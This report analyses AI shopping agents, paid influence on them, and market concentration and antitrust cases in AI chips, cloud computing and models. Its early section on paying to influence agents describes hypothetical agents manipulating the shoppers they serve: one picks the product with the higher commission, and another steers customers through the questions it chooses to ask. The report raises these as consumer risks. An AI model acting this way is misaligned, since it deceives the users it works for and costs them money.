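In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) built a test environment in which AI agents shop for products, and examined how price, ratings, reviews, position on the page and sponsorship affected the agents' choices. The agents tended to avoid products labelled "sponsored" and to favour those the platform endorsed.

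This result threatens sponsored listings in their present form, but not paid influence in general. A shop that can no longer sell a "sponsored" label profitably could sell endorsements instead, which shoppers would find harder to recognise as advertising. If an advertisement moves a product up the page and an agent tends to choose products near the top, the better position could also offset the label's negative effect. Agents' choices depend on the underlying model, so a seller might need different tactics for each agent, and a new version of a model could make those tactics useless.

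### Paying to influence agents

Sellers will still want to influence purchases made by agents. The shoe seller above would pay up to $20 for a sale it would otherwise lose, whether the money went to a search engine, a shop or the owner of an agent.

An agent's owner could charge the seller a commission on each sale. Suppose two cameras suit a customer equally well. One costs $480, and its seller pays a commission of 2 per cent, or $9.60. The other costs $500, and its seller pays 10 per cent, or $50. An agent that maximises its owner's income will choose the second camera, so the customer will pay $20 more and may never see an advertisement.

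An agent can also influence a purchase without changing how products are ranked. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses simulated purchases to examine how an agent might steer customers through the questions it asks. If a tent's main advantage is waterproofing, an agent paid by its maker could ask how much rain the customer expects and never ask about weight. Its answers could all still be accurate. The simulation involved no human shoppers, so it can show that such influence is possible but not how well it works on people.

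In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, which involved people, labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's persuasiveness. Rules that only require agents to disclose payments may therefore give shoppers little protection. *Advertising in AI Models*, a 2026 commentary in the *Journal of Public Policy and Marketing*, argues that merging advertisements into AI answers threatens free markets and consumers' autonomy.

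Whether an AI agent's provider takes money from sellers depends a lot on who pays for the agent. A customer who pays $20 a month can reasonably expect the provider to refuse sellers' money, and has a reason to cancel if it doesn't. The provider of a free agent needs another source of income, and sellers are the obvious one. But the provider of a paid agent might also take commissions if customers couldn't detect them.

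Competition between AI agents would help shoppers. If they could easily compare agents, one that regularly chose worse products would lose customers, and sellers might spend less on marketing and more on lowering prices. If instead most people used one of two or three agents, each agent's owner could charge sellers for access to its customers, as large shops do now. The shops would lose advertising income, but shoppers would still pay for these charges in the price of what they bought.

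## Chips and data centres: who supplies, finances and owns the AI developers

Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI receive 86 per cent of US business spending on AI models. Yet they own very little of the computing they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. They rent most of it from cloud companies, which buy many of their chips from Nvidia. Some of these suppliers also own shares in the developers, resell their models and build competing ones.

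### Nvidia and its suppliers

Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8 per cent. At that margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs about $7,600 to make.

Nvidia needs little of this margin to recover its development costs. Its operating expenses, including research, were only $9.2 billion, while its operating profit was $77.5 billion, almost twice Alphabet's. Nvidia may earn part of the margin by making better chips, but customers with good alternatives would probably not pay four times the cost of production for long.

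Estimates of Nvidia's market share differ widely. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, put it at about 90 per cent of the market for AI chips, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) put it at about three-fifths of AI computing power. The estimates probably differ because Google has kept most of its own chips, the TPUs, to use or rent out. Sales figures exclude those chips, but measures of computing power include them. The market is highly concentrated on either estimate, since Nvidia's share alone adds 8,100 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) on the first and 3,600 on the second.

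Nvidia designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. TSMC also makes most of the chips that compete with Nvidia's, including AMD's and Google's. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A market with only three sellers has a Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index of at least 3,333. A customer who replaces Nvidia's chips with Google's therefore still depends on TSMC and the same few memory makers, and a long interruption to production in Taiwan would affect almost every AI developer.

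Nvidia secures supplies by ordering far ahead. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is about 13 times the cost of the goods it sold in the latest quarter. These orders can leave rivals short of manufacturing capacity, but they leave Nvidia with a large bill if demand falls.

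### Rival chips

The largest buyers can avoid Nvidia's margin by designing their own chips. Suppose a cloud company spends $3 billion designing a chip that costs $12,000 to make and does the work of a $30,000 Nvidia chip. It recovers the design cost after about 170,000 chips. A company that needs a million chips saves $15 billion overall, while one that needs 10,000 is much better off buying from Nvidia.

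Google and Amazon have both developed their own chips and, as 虎嗅网 reported, now sell them to other companies as well. OpenAI is developing a chip with Broadcom, and Anthropic has signed contracts worth tens of billions of dollars for non-Nvidia chips. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* reported that AMD and other rivals were winning customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026.

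These rivals still sell much less than Nvidia. AMD's data-centre business earned $6.7 billion in a recent quarter, when Nvidia's total quarterly revenue was already above $90 billion. To switch, many customers would also have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's chips. Custom chips should be most competitive at running finished models, which is a more predictable task than training new ones. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading to that work too.

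Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71 or 72 per cent in the next quarter. Competition might be one cause, but more expensive memory or the cost of introducing a new product could also reduce it. A fall that lasted several quarters, while Nvidia's customers bought more TPUs, would be much stronger evidence that rivals had weakened its position.

Nvidia's bargaining power also depends on the customer. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the latest quarter, and Epoch AI notes that four or five customers have supplied about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024. Customers this large can credibly threaten to use their own chips, whereas smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, mostly cannot.

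### Who owns the computing

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon had 26 per cent of the market, Microsoft 19 and Google 16 (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Oracle and Alibaba had 4 per cent each, and no other company had more than 3.

These figures cover all kinds of cloud computing, including ordinary websites and databases. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was the largest owner, with about 25 per cent, mostly in TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they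 rented abroad.

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, comparing each kind of chip's maximum speed with that of Nvidia's widely used H100. Google's seventh-generation TPU, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. This method overstates the power of chips that reach their maximum speed less often in practice than the H100 does. The estimates rely on analysts' reports and company accounts, because most owners do not publish how many chips they have.

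| Layer | Largest firm | Approximate HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by sales | Nvidia, 90% | at least 8,100 |
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia, 60% | at least 3,600 |
| Models sold to US businesses | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Amazon, 26% | 1,360 |
| Ownership of AI computing | Google, 25% | at least 1,150 |

The figure for ownership assumes that the other four large owners have equal shares, which gives the lowest possible index. On these numbers, cloud computing is much less concentrated than either the chips it uses or the models that run on it. But the index treats the cloud companies as independent sellers, and a developer that has built its software for one company's chips or signed a long contract may be unable to switch providers.

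Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers together probably used less than half. The owners of this capacity use much of the rest for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show.

### Suppliers that are also shareholders

The best account of the deals between cloud companies and AI developers is still the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based partly on confidential documents. It covers three partnerships, and its investment figures are those that the companies or the press had made public by January 2025.

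| Cloud company | Developer | Investment | The cloud company's own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $13.75 billion | MAI |
| Amazon | Anthropic | $8 billion | Nova |
| Google | Anthropic | $2.55 billion | Gemini |

The links have multiplied since then. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft announced that it held about 27 per cent of the company, a share that later sales will have changed, and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Anthropic had promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, according to Kahn's report on its first prospectus. Three of these four companies own shares in Anthropic, and all four compete with it.

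FTC staff found that the cloud companies received equity in the developers and certain rights to share in their revenue. They also received varying degrees of consultation rights, control and exclusivity. The developers received discounted computing, but had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud. The agreements also let the partners share staff, training data and technical information.

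Resale can make partners compete to sell the same model. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a bank pays $1 million to use one of these models through Microsoft, OpenAI gets nothing. If the bank buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI receives the $1 million but must pay for the computing and give Microsoft a share of it. Microsoft therefore earns something from OpenAI's direct sales, but probably more from its own.

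### Following an invested dollar

Critics call these deals circular because some of the investment comes back to the investor as revenue. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 in a developer, which spends 80 cents of it on computing from the cloud company. The cloud company reports 80 cents of revenue and, if the computing costs 50 cents to supply, 30 cents of profit.

New investors then buy shares in the developer at twice the original price. The cloud company's stake is now worth $2, and it may report a further gain of $1, although it has received no cash from that gain. This would bring its total reported profit to $1.30. It has paid out $1.50 and received 80 cents, so it has 70 cents less cash than when it started, and nobody outside the deal has yet bought any AI.

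The arrangement also reduces the investor's risk. If the developer fails, the cloud company loses 70 cents instead of the full dollar. FTC staff suggested that limiting losses might be one purpose of these terms.

Sellers in many industries finance their customers, and this does little harm when the customers can eventually pay from their own sales. Anthropic can do so at present, since its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was well above its spending on computing. OpenAI cannot yet. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026 but projected only about $35 billion of revenue. Investors must cover the difference and all its other costs.

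Nvidia also finances some of its customers. Its data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, and these customers accounted for more than half of the growth in its data-centre revenue. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) argues that neoclouds and AI developers need Nvidia's financial support, and that Nvidia has begun tightening its terms. Their share of its data-centre sales slipped only from 45.3 to 44.1 per cent in one quarter, and their purchases still grew in dollars, so most of this demand does not seem to have depended on easy terms.

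US securities regulators are examining Nvidia's accounting. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) describes the effect on Nvidia's shares. The inquiry is at an early stage and may end without charges, according to *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (Hürriyet Daily News). Press reports have not established exactly what the inquiry covers, so it is not evidence that Nvidia's sales to customers it finances were improper.

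### How a supplier could harm competition

A cloud company that also sells models can hurt a rival developer by refusing to sell it computing. Suppose a developer wants to buy $10 million of computing, on which the cloud company would earn $3 million of profit, and use it to make $20 million of sales. If the cloud company refuses and the developer cannot find capacity elsewhere, some of the developer's customers will switch to the cloud company's own model. If they bring $8 million of sales, half of it profit, the cloud company gains $4 million and loses $3 million, leaving it $1 million better off. If they bring only $4 million of sales at the same margin, it gains $2 million and ends up $1 million worse off.

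When computing is scarce, a cloud company has more reason to refuse to supply a rival, because it can sell the same capacity to someone else and lose nothing. Sean (2026) reported in *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* that all three of the largest clouds were short of capacity in the third quarter. Instead of refusing outright, a supplier could put a rival at the back of the queue for new chips, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary delay.

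Owning part of the developer has the opposite effect. If the cloud company owns a tenth of a developer that would have made $10 million of profit, refusing to supply it costs the cloud company another $1 million, which cancels its gain in the first case. The stake protects only that developer, and it gives the cloud company an extra reason to ration computing to the developer's competitors.

Google constantly has to make this kind of choice. By Epoch AI's estimates, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used between a fifth and a half of the computing Google owned at the end of 2025. The rest was available for search, advertising and cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google has continued to supply Anthropic while Gemini's share of US business spending on models fell by more than half. This is reasonably good evidence that Google has not cut off its rival to protect Gemini, though it could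 still be giving Gemini smaller advantages, such as earlier access to new chips.

A cloud company can also favour its own model by making it the default or including it in a discount on other services. A customer with $5 million of unused cloud credit, for example, may choose a slightly worse model because the credit covers it.

Suppliers also gain an advantage from what they learn about developers. A developer has to tell its supplier months ahead how many chips it needs, so the supplier may learn about a large new model long before the public does. FTC staff found that the agreements gave cloud companies access to developers' financial data, customer usage figures and confidential chip plans, and warned that the companies could use this information to build competing products. Nvidia may soon have a similar advantage because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers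 publish open-weight models.

In an FTC press release, Lina Khan, then FTC chair, said the report showed how such partnerships could "create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need. Two commissioners dissented in part. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, stressed that AI could drive innovation and economic growth. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* said the study had found nothing disturbing. But FTC staff described what the contracts made possible and did not set out to decide whether anyone had broken the law, so the absence of a finding of harm is little evidence of whether harm occurred.

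Later developments have eased the worry about lock-in somewhat. Anthropic now buys computing from at least four large suppliers and from smaller ones such as Nscale and Lambda, and OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and Google, whose models compete with its own. But a developer that owes each of its suppliers tens of billions of dollars is still not free to leave any of them.

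### When integration lowers costs

Common ownership of several layers can also benefit customers. Suppose a batch of AI work costs $2 to process, and customers would buy 2 million batches at $8 or 4 million at $6. A separate computing supplier charges the developer $6, and the developer charges customers $8. The supplier earns $8 million and the developer $4 million. If one firm owned both the supplier and the developer, it could charge customers $6 and earn $16 million. Customers would pay less, and the firm would earn more than the separate firms' combined $12 million, because it would add one markup instead of two.

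This benefit is largest where the supplier's markup is high, as it is in chips. Google can run Gemini on TPUs without paying Nvidia's margin, and engineers who design a chip and a model together can leave out chip features that the model does not need. Whether customers get any of the saving depends on how much competition Google faces in selling models.

Integration also creates most of the competition that Nvidia faces, since few companies other than the hyperscalers could afford to develop a serious alternative. A rule that stopped cloud companies from making chips would therefore protect Nvidia. Regulators could keep more of the benefit of integration by requiring cloud companies to offer computing to rival developers on equal terms, though they would find it hard to check whether customers were being served in the right order.

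### A few lasting owners

The five largest owners' share of AI computing rose from 63 to 71 per cent in less than two years, which is the main evidence that control by a few owners will last. These companies can pay for data centres with profits from their other businesses, but a developer that wants to become independent has to find the money for its own while still renting computing from them.

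In the cloud market, by contrast, the largest companies' combined share has fallen. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at 63 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, after two years of slow increases. A year later it was about 61 per cent. Amazon's share fell by three percentage points, while SpaceX, CoreWeave and Anthropic each reached 2 or 3 per cent. The two trends are compatible because the ownership figures include Meta, which has no established cloud business, and chips that the other companies keep for their own use. The ownership figures also stop at the end of 2025, before much of the newcomers' growth.

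Developers are also trying to own more of their computing hardware. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. This would make it less dependent on the companies that rent it computing power, but it would still be buying chips from Google, its competitor and shareholder.

### A collapse that spreads

The other risk is that the industry is building too much. Alphabet and Meta alone spent $86 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, and both spent more cash than their operations brought in. Nvidia's data-centre sales reached an annual rate of about $430 billion, which excludes spending on buildings, electricity and other companies' chips. By comparison, Menlo Ventures estimated businesses' annual spending on deployed AI at $177 billion.

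This comparison exaggerates the gap, because chips last for several years and companies also use them for advertising, consumer services and research. Demand has also grown quickly. OpenAI used about 17 times as much computing at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, and the electrical capacity it used rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Still, spending on this scale makes sense only if revenue keeps growing for years.

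Chip sales could fall sharply even if demand for AI did not. Suppose the world has computing equal to 20 million H100s and adds 10 million in a year. If customers want only 5 million more the following year, chip sales halve, even though customers are using more computing than ever. Nvidia would still have its supply commitments, and TSMC and the memory makers would have factories built for larger orders.

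An actual fall in demand would do more damage because the same companies are linked in several ways. If a large developer could not pay for its computing, its cloud supplier would lose revenue, have empty data centres and have to write down its stake in the developer, all at the same time. The supplier would then order fewer chips from Nvidia, which might also lose money it had invested in the same developer or lent to other customers.

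The largest companies could probably survive this. Nvidia made $77.5 billion of operating profit in one quarter and gave $28.1 billion to its shareholders. It could keep some of that money in a bad year. Neoclouds are more exposed because they have no search engine or online shop to support them. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many newcomers would struggle to become profitable and that he expected consolidation. The hyperscalers could then buy data centres cheaply from failed competitors, so a collapse might increase concentration.

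People who fear lasting control mostly assume that computing will stay scarce, which would make its owners powerful, while people who fear a collapse assume that it will become too plentiful for its owners to recover their costs. The two groups also disagree about how long chips stay useful. A $30,000 chip that earns $10,000 a year after running costs makes a $20,000 profit over five years, but it loses $10,000 if better chips make it worthless after two.

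The rent for older chips would help to settle both disagreements. If a three-year-old chip still rents for most of its original price, computing is scarce and the owners are in a strong position. If rents fall much faster than newer chips improve, the industry has probably built too much. Renegotiated contracts would be another sign of overbuilding, particularly if cloud companies let developers postpone payments or lent them the money to pay. If rents stayed high and newcomers paid more or waited longer than a cloud company's partners for the same chips, that would be better evidence of harmful control than any market share.

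## Competition cases against Google and the cloud firms

The main competition cases against technology companies began over search engines and advertising, before businesses spent much on AI. Courts and regulators are now applying the same laws to chatbots and cloud computing. So far these laws cover the cloud services that businesses use to run AI much better than they cover the sale of AI models.

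### The US search case

An American company can lawfully have a monopoly, but Section 2 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids it to gain or keep one by shutting out rivals instead of offering a better product. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had broken this law in two markets, general search and the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google handled about 90 per cent of American searches, and in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to companies such as Apple to be the default search engine. About half of American searches came through devices and browsers covered by these contracts, so rivals received fewer of the searches they needed to improve their own engines.

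The Justice Department then sought what CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today* called sweeping penalties. It wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. In September 2025 Mehta refused both requests and ordered three main remedies, to last six years:

- Google may not sign exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It can still pay to be the default, but Mehta later limited each default contract to one year.
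- It must give qualified competitors some data from its search index and some data on how users respond to results.
- It must sell these competitors search results and search advertisements for a limited time, while they build their own.

Generative AI played little part in the 2024 ruling, but a year later Mehta wrote that it had changed the course of the case. Tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into a search engine. He thought the chatbots' developers were better placed to challenge Google than almost any search company had been for decades. He saw this as a reason for restraint, because new competitors might achieve what a breakup was supposed to. But Google might use the same kinds of contract to dominate chatbots, so he extended the orders to the Gemini app.

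His forecast has only partly come true. ChatGPT competes with Google much more for users' questions than for advertisers' money, and search advertising was one of the two monopolies that Mehta found.

The judge's orders on AI concern products that reach people through phones and browsers. They bar Google from paying Samsung to install Gemini and no other chatbot, but they would probably not apply if Google Cloud gave a bank a discount for using only Gemini models. Developers that sell to businesses could still benefit from the data sharing, since an agent that does research needs a good search index.

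Both sides have appealed. Google's central argument is that "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). Enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the finding of monopoly and also stop Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Google and the Justice Department asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), and the appeal is still undecided. If Google wins outright, the orders on Gemini will end along with the others.

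Google and the enforcers disagree about what the existing orders require. Google says the enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond Judge Mehta's decision, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### Advertising technology

Google's other big American case is about the systems that place advertisements on other companies' websites. A publisher's ad server offers the space on a page, and an ad exchange auctions it to advertisers. Google owns the leading ad server, DFP, and the leading exchange, AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had broken the law by monopolising both markets and tying the two products together.

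Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, describes policies that strengthened Google's ad tech monopoly. One of them, "Last Look", let Google's ad exchange, AdX, see the best rival bid before making its own. If a rival exchange offered $2.00 and AdX had an advertiser willing to pay $3.00, AdX could win at $2.01. Without seeing the rival's bid, AdX might have offered $2.60, which is 59 cents more for the publisher.

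The Justice Department and 17 states asked Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and DFP. On 2 September 2026 she refused, and ordered only changes to how Google runs them. She also declined to make Google publish the code behind DFP's auctions (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*). The Justice Department praised the outcome but did not rule out an appeal (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Google is appealing against the monopoly ruling itself.

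In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for much the same conduct under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. Its preliminary view was that Google could end its conflict of interest only by selling part of the business. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this view with Brinkema's decision. The Commission has apparently not ordered a sale yet, and the American ruling will probably make one harder to justify.

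The finding on tying may be the part of the case most relevant to business AI. If a cloud company sold a popular model only to customers who also bought its database, a rival database company could cite Brinkema's ruling. The rival would first have to show that the cloud company had enough market power over the model.

### Would an AI developer count as a monopolist?

The Sherman Act applies to AI developers, but a case against one would be difficult to win today. American judges often cite a 1945 decision on the aluminium producer Alcoa, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90 per cent share is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent is doubtful and 33 per cent is not enough. Menlo Ventures puts Anthropic's share of US business spending on models at 55 per cent. Anthropic's lead is also recent, since OpenAI led the market as late as 2023, whereas Google held its share of search for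 more than a decade.

The threshold is lower in Europe, where courts generally presume that a company with a stable market share of 50 per cent or more is dominant. Anthropic passed that level only in the past year, and Menlo's figure is for the United States, so a case would be premature even in Europe.

In either place, enforcers would also have to show that the developer shut out rivals or otherwise abused its position. Releasing a product that competes with a customer's, as Anthropic did to Spellbook, is usually legal. Long minimum-spend contracts could be a problem if they covered most of the market, but most of Anthropic's sales do not involve them.

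### Cloud computing under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) lets regulators act without proving abuse. The Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for a particular service, and a list of duties and bans then applies. To qualify, the company must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched and durable position. The Commission normally presumes that a company meets these conditions if it reaches certain thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU.

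Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure cloud services do not meet the numerical thresholds. Counting users works badly for a cloud service, because five million people might use a bank's app that runs on AWS, but only the bank is Amazon's customer. In November 2025 the Commission therefore opened investigations based on other evidence, such as switching costs and vertical integration.

In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary position that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure should come under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It found that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when businesses chose a cloud provider, and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the extra demand that AI created.

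The Commission made the designations final on 8 December 2026, giving Amazon and Microsoft six months to comply. According to Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*, the Commission found that technical features unique to each platform make switching difficult and that investment in AI adds to customers' dependence. A third investigation, into whether the DMA's current rules suit cloud computing, is still open.

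Amazon and Microsoft must not favour their own services and must make it easier for customers to move their data (Inside IT, *EU will AWS und Azure strenger regulieren*, 2026). The DMA also bars a gatekeeper from using its business customers' non-public data to compete with them. This could help AI developers. If Anthropic's use of AWS revealed that it was preparing a large new model, Amazon could not use that information to plan its own Nova models. But the rule might not cover the confidential information that Amazon receives as an investor.

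AWS says the decision is wrong on the facts and the law and will challenge it in court. Microsoft complains that the Commission ignored the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini. Microsoft has an obvious interest in seeing its rival regulated, but its complaint has some merit because Google Cloud is not far behind Azure in size and is growing fast. However, the test requires an entrenched position, and the Commission found that AWS and Azure had led the European market for about 20 years, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB, bulut bilişim hizmetlerinde Amazon ve Microsoft'u "eşik bekçisi" olarak belirledi*.

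The designations do not cover what Anthropic and OpenAI sell directly, so a business may gain some protection if it buys Claude through AWS but not if it buys it from Anthropic.

### Britain's cloud and search investigations

The CMA ended a long investigation of the British cloud market in July 2025. It concluded that features of the market had an "adverse effect on competition", which was the legal test. DCD's *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA* reported that AWS and Microsoft would face further investigations into whether they had "strategic market status". That status, the British counterpart of gatekeeper status, requires entrenched market power and strategic significance.

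The CMA began with Microsoft's business software. On 16 October 2026 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for that software, and it must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026). Ingham reports in *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (2026) that the CMA cited barriers to switching and is examining bundling and the position of rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

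This case is the closest to the sale of AI to businesses. Suppose an office pays $30 per employee for Microsoft's software and would pay another $20 for an AI assistant. If Copilot can read every document and calendar while Claude can read only files that staff upload, Microsoft may win the extra $20 with a weaker model. The CMA could require Microsoft to give rival assistants the same access, but only after a final designation and a further decision about Microsoft's conduct.

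The CMA has not yet gone as far as the EU on cloud services themselves. It said in October that AWS and Microsoft could do more to remove barriers to switching and to using several clouds, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). Computer Weekly's opinion article *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance* warns that large technology companies often find ways around regulators' instructions, and calls for enforceable commitments soon.

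The CMA gave Google strategic market status for general search in October 2025. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed rules on fair ranking and on choice screens, which ask users to pick a search engine. It also proposed letting publishers keep their pages out of AI answers. These measures deal with consumers' searches and have little to do with the models Google sells to businesses.

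### Reviews of AI partnerships

Britain's CMA has examined cloud companies' stakes in AI developers under merger law, but most of the partnerships it examined did not pass the first stage. At that stage, the CMA must establish that one company has gained at least "material influence" over another and that the deal is large enough. Only then does it ask whether the deal could substantially lessen competition.

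| Partnership | CMA's decision | Main reason for taking no action |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | Microsoft had no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | A merger, but one that would not substantially harm competition |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had no material influence |
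| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft's influence had not grown into control |

The European Commission decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI. In the United States, the FTC published its staff's findings on partnerships between cloud firms and AI developers but brought no case against them.

Only the decision on Inflection dealt with harm to competition, so the other four do not show that the partnerships were harmless. The reason for clearing Amazon's stake is also out of date. If just 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from Britain, that would be about $680 million a year at the third-quarter rate, several times the current British threshold of £100 million. The CMA can't normally reopen an old deal, but it could review a new investment if the investor gained enough influence. Merger law applies much more easily to full acquisitions, such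 as Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face.

### Acting early or waiting

Competition cases can take many years. The Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, won in 2024 and was still arguing about remedies in late 2026. A case against an AI supplier that began now and took as long would still be unresolved in 2032. The market can also change during a case. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 for buying Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta, which by then competed with TikTok, no longer had a monopoly.

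*The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) argues that neither judge took away the tools Google used to break the law. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies and filed briefs supporting the government. Critics like him want regulators to intervene before one firm comes to dominate a market, because a late remedy leaves that firm with the profits and customers it gained illegally.

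But early intervention can target the wrong company. Rules written in 2023 to protect rivals from OpenAI would have restrained a firm that was about to lose its lead anyway, and might have helped weaker products survive. Regulation could also make investors less willing to fund new models and data centres. There is little sign of this in the cloud market, where spending rose hugely during the investigations, but the EU's rules have not yet taken effect.

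The case for early rules is therefore much stronger for cloud computing than for AI models, because the leading cloud firms have hardly changed in two decades, while the leading model developers changed within three years. Agent platforms may fall in between. Few companies depend on them heavily yet, so rules on moving an agent's records between platforms would be easy to introduce now, and more useful than the same rules introduced after years of lock-in.

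### What each remedy could fix

Data sharing makes sense when a product is better because more people use it. Judge Mehta found that Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. For an unusual search, such as one for old boiler parts, Google might have 900 users' clicks to learn from, while its rivals have 100 between them. Sharing the clicks directly reduces that advantage, though a rival that only copied Google's rankings would give users nothing new.

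The same data-sharing remedy would work poorly for business AI. Heavier use has not kept early leaders ahead, and the data are often customers' confidential records. A bank would object if its agents' conversations were shared with its AI supplier's competitors. It would benefit more from a usable copy of its own records that it could take to a new supplier.

Limits on exclusive contracts help rivals that have a good product but cannot reach customers, though they may not be enough when the leader can outbid everyone. Evidence at the search trial showed that Google paid Apple 36 per cent of the revenue from searches in Apple's Safari browser. If those searches earn Google $10 billion, Apple receives $3.6 billion. A rival that earned half as much per search would have to give Apple 72 per cent of its revenue to match that. In the appeal, state enforcers say Google will remain "free to buy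 tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. A ban on payments could backfire because Apple might keep Google as the default for free, and Google would then keep the $3.6 billion in this example.

A one-year limit on minimum-spend contracts for AI models would let rivals compete for each customer every year. It would also make developers' income less certain, and they need some certainty to sign the long computing contracts that lower their costs. The limit would do little good while few customers make long commitments.

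Interoperability rules require products from different companies to work together, which should lower switching costs. Their value depends on which cost keeps the customer from leaving. Suppose a company stores a million gigabytes in one cloud and would pay five cents per gigabyte, or $50,000, to move them. If it must also spend $2 million rewriting software that works only on that cloud, abolishing the transfer fee will hardly affect its decision. The EU's Data Act bans switching charges from January 2027, but the Commission's findings suggest that proprietary features are the bigger obstacle. Common technical standards could reduce the cost of rewriting software, but they might delay new features that they don't yet cover.

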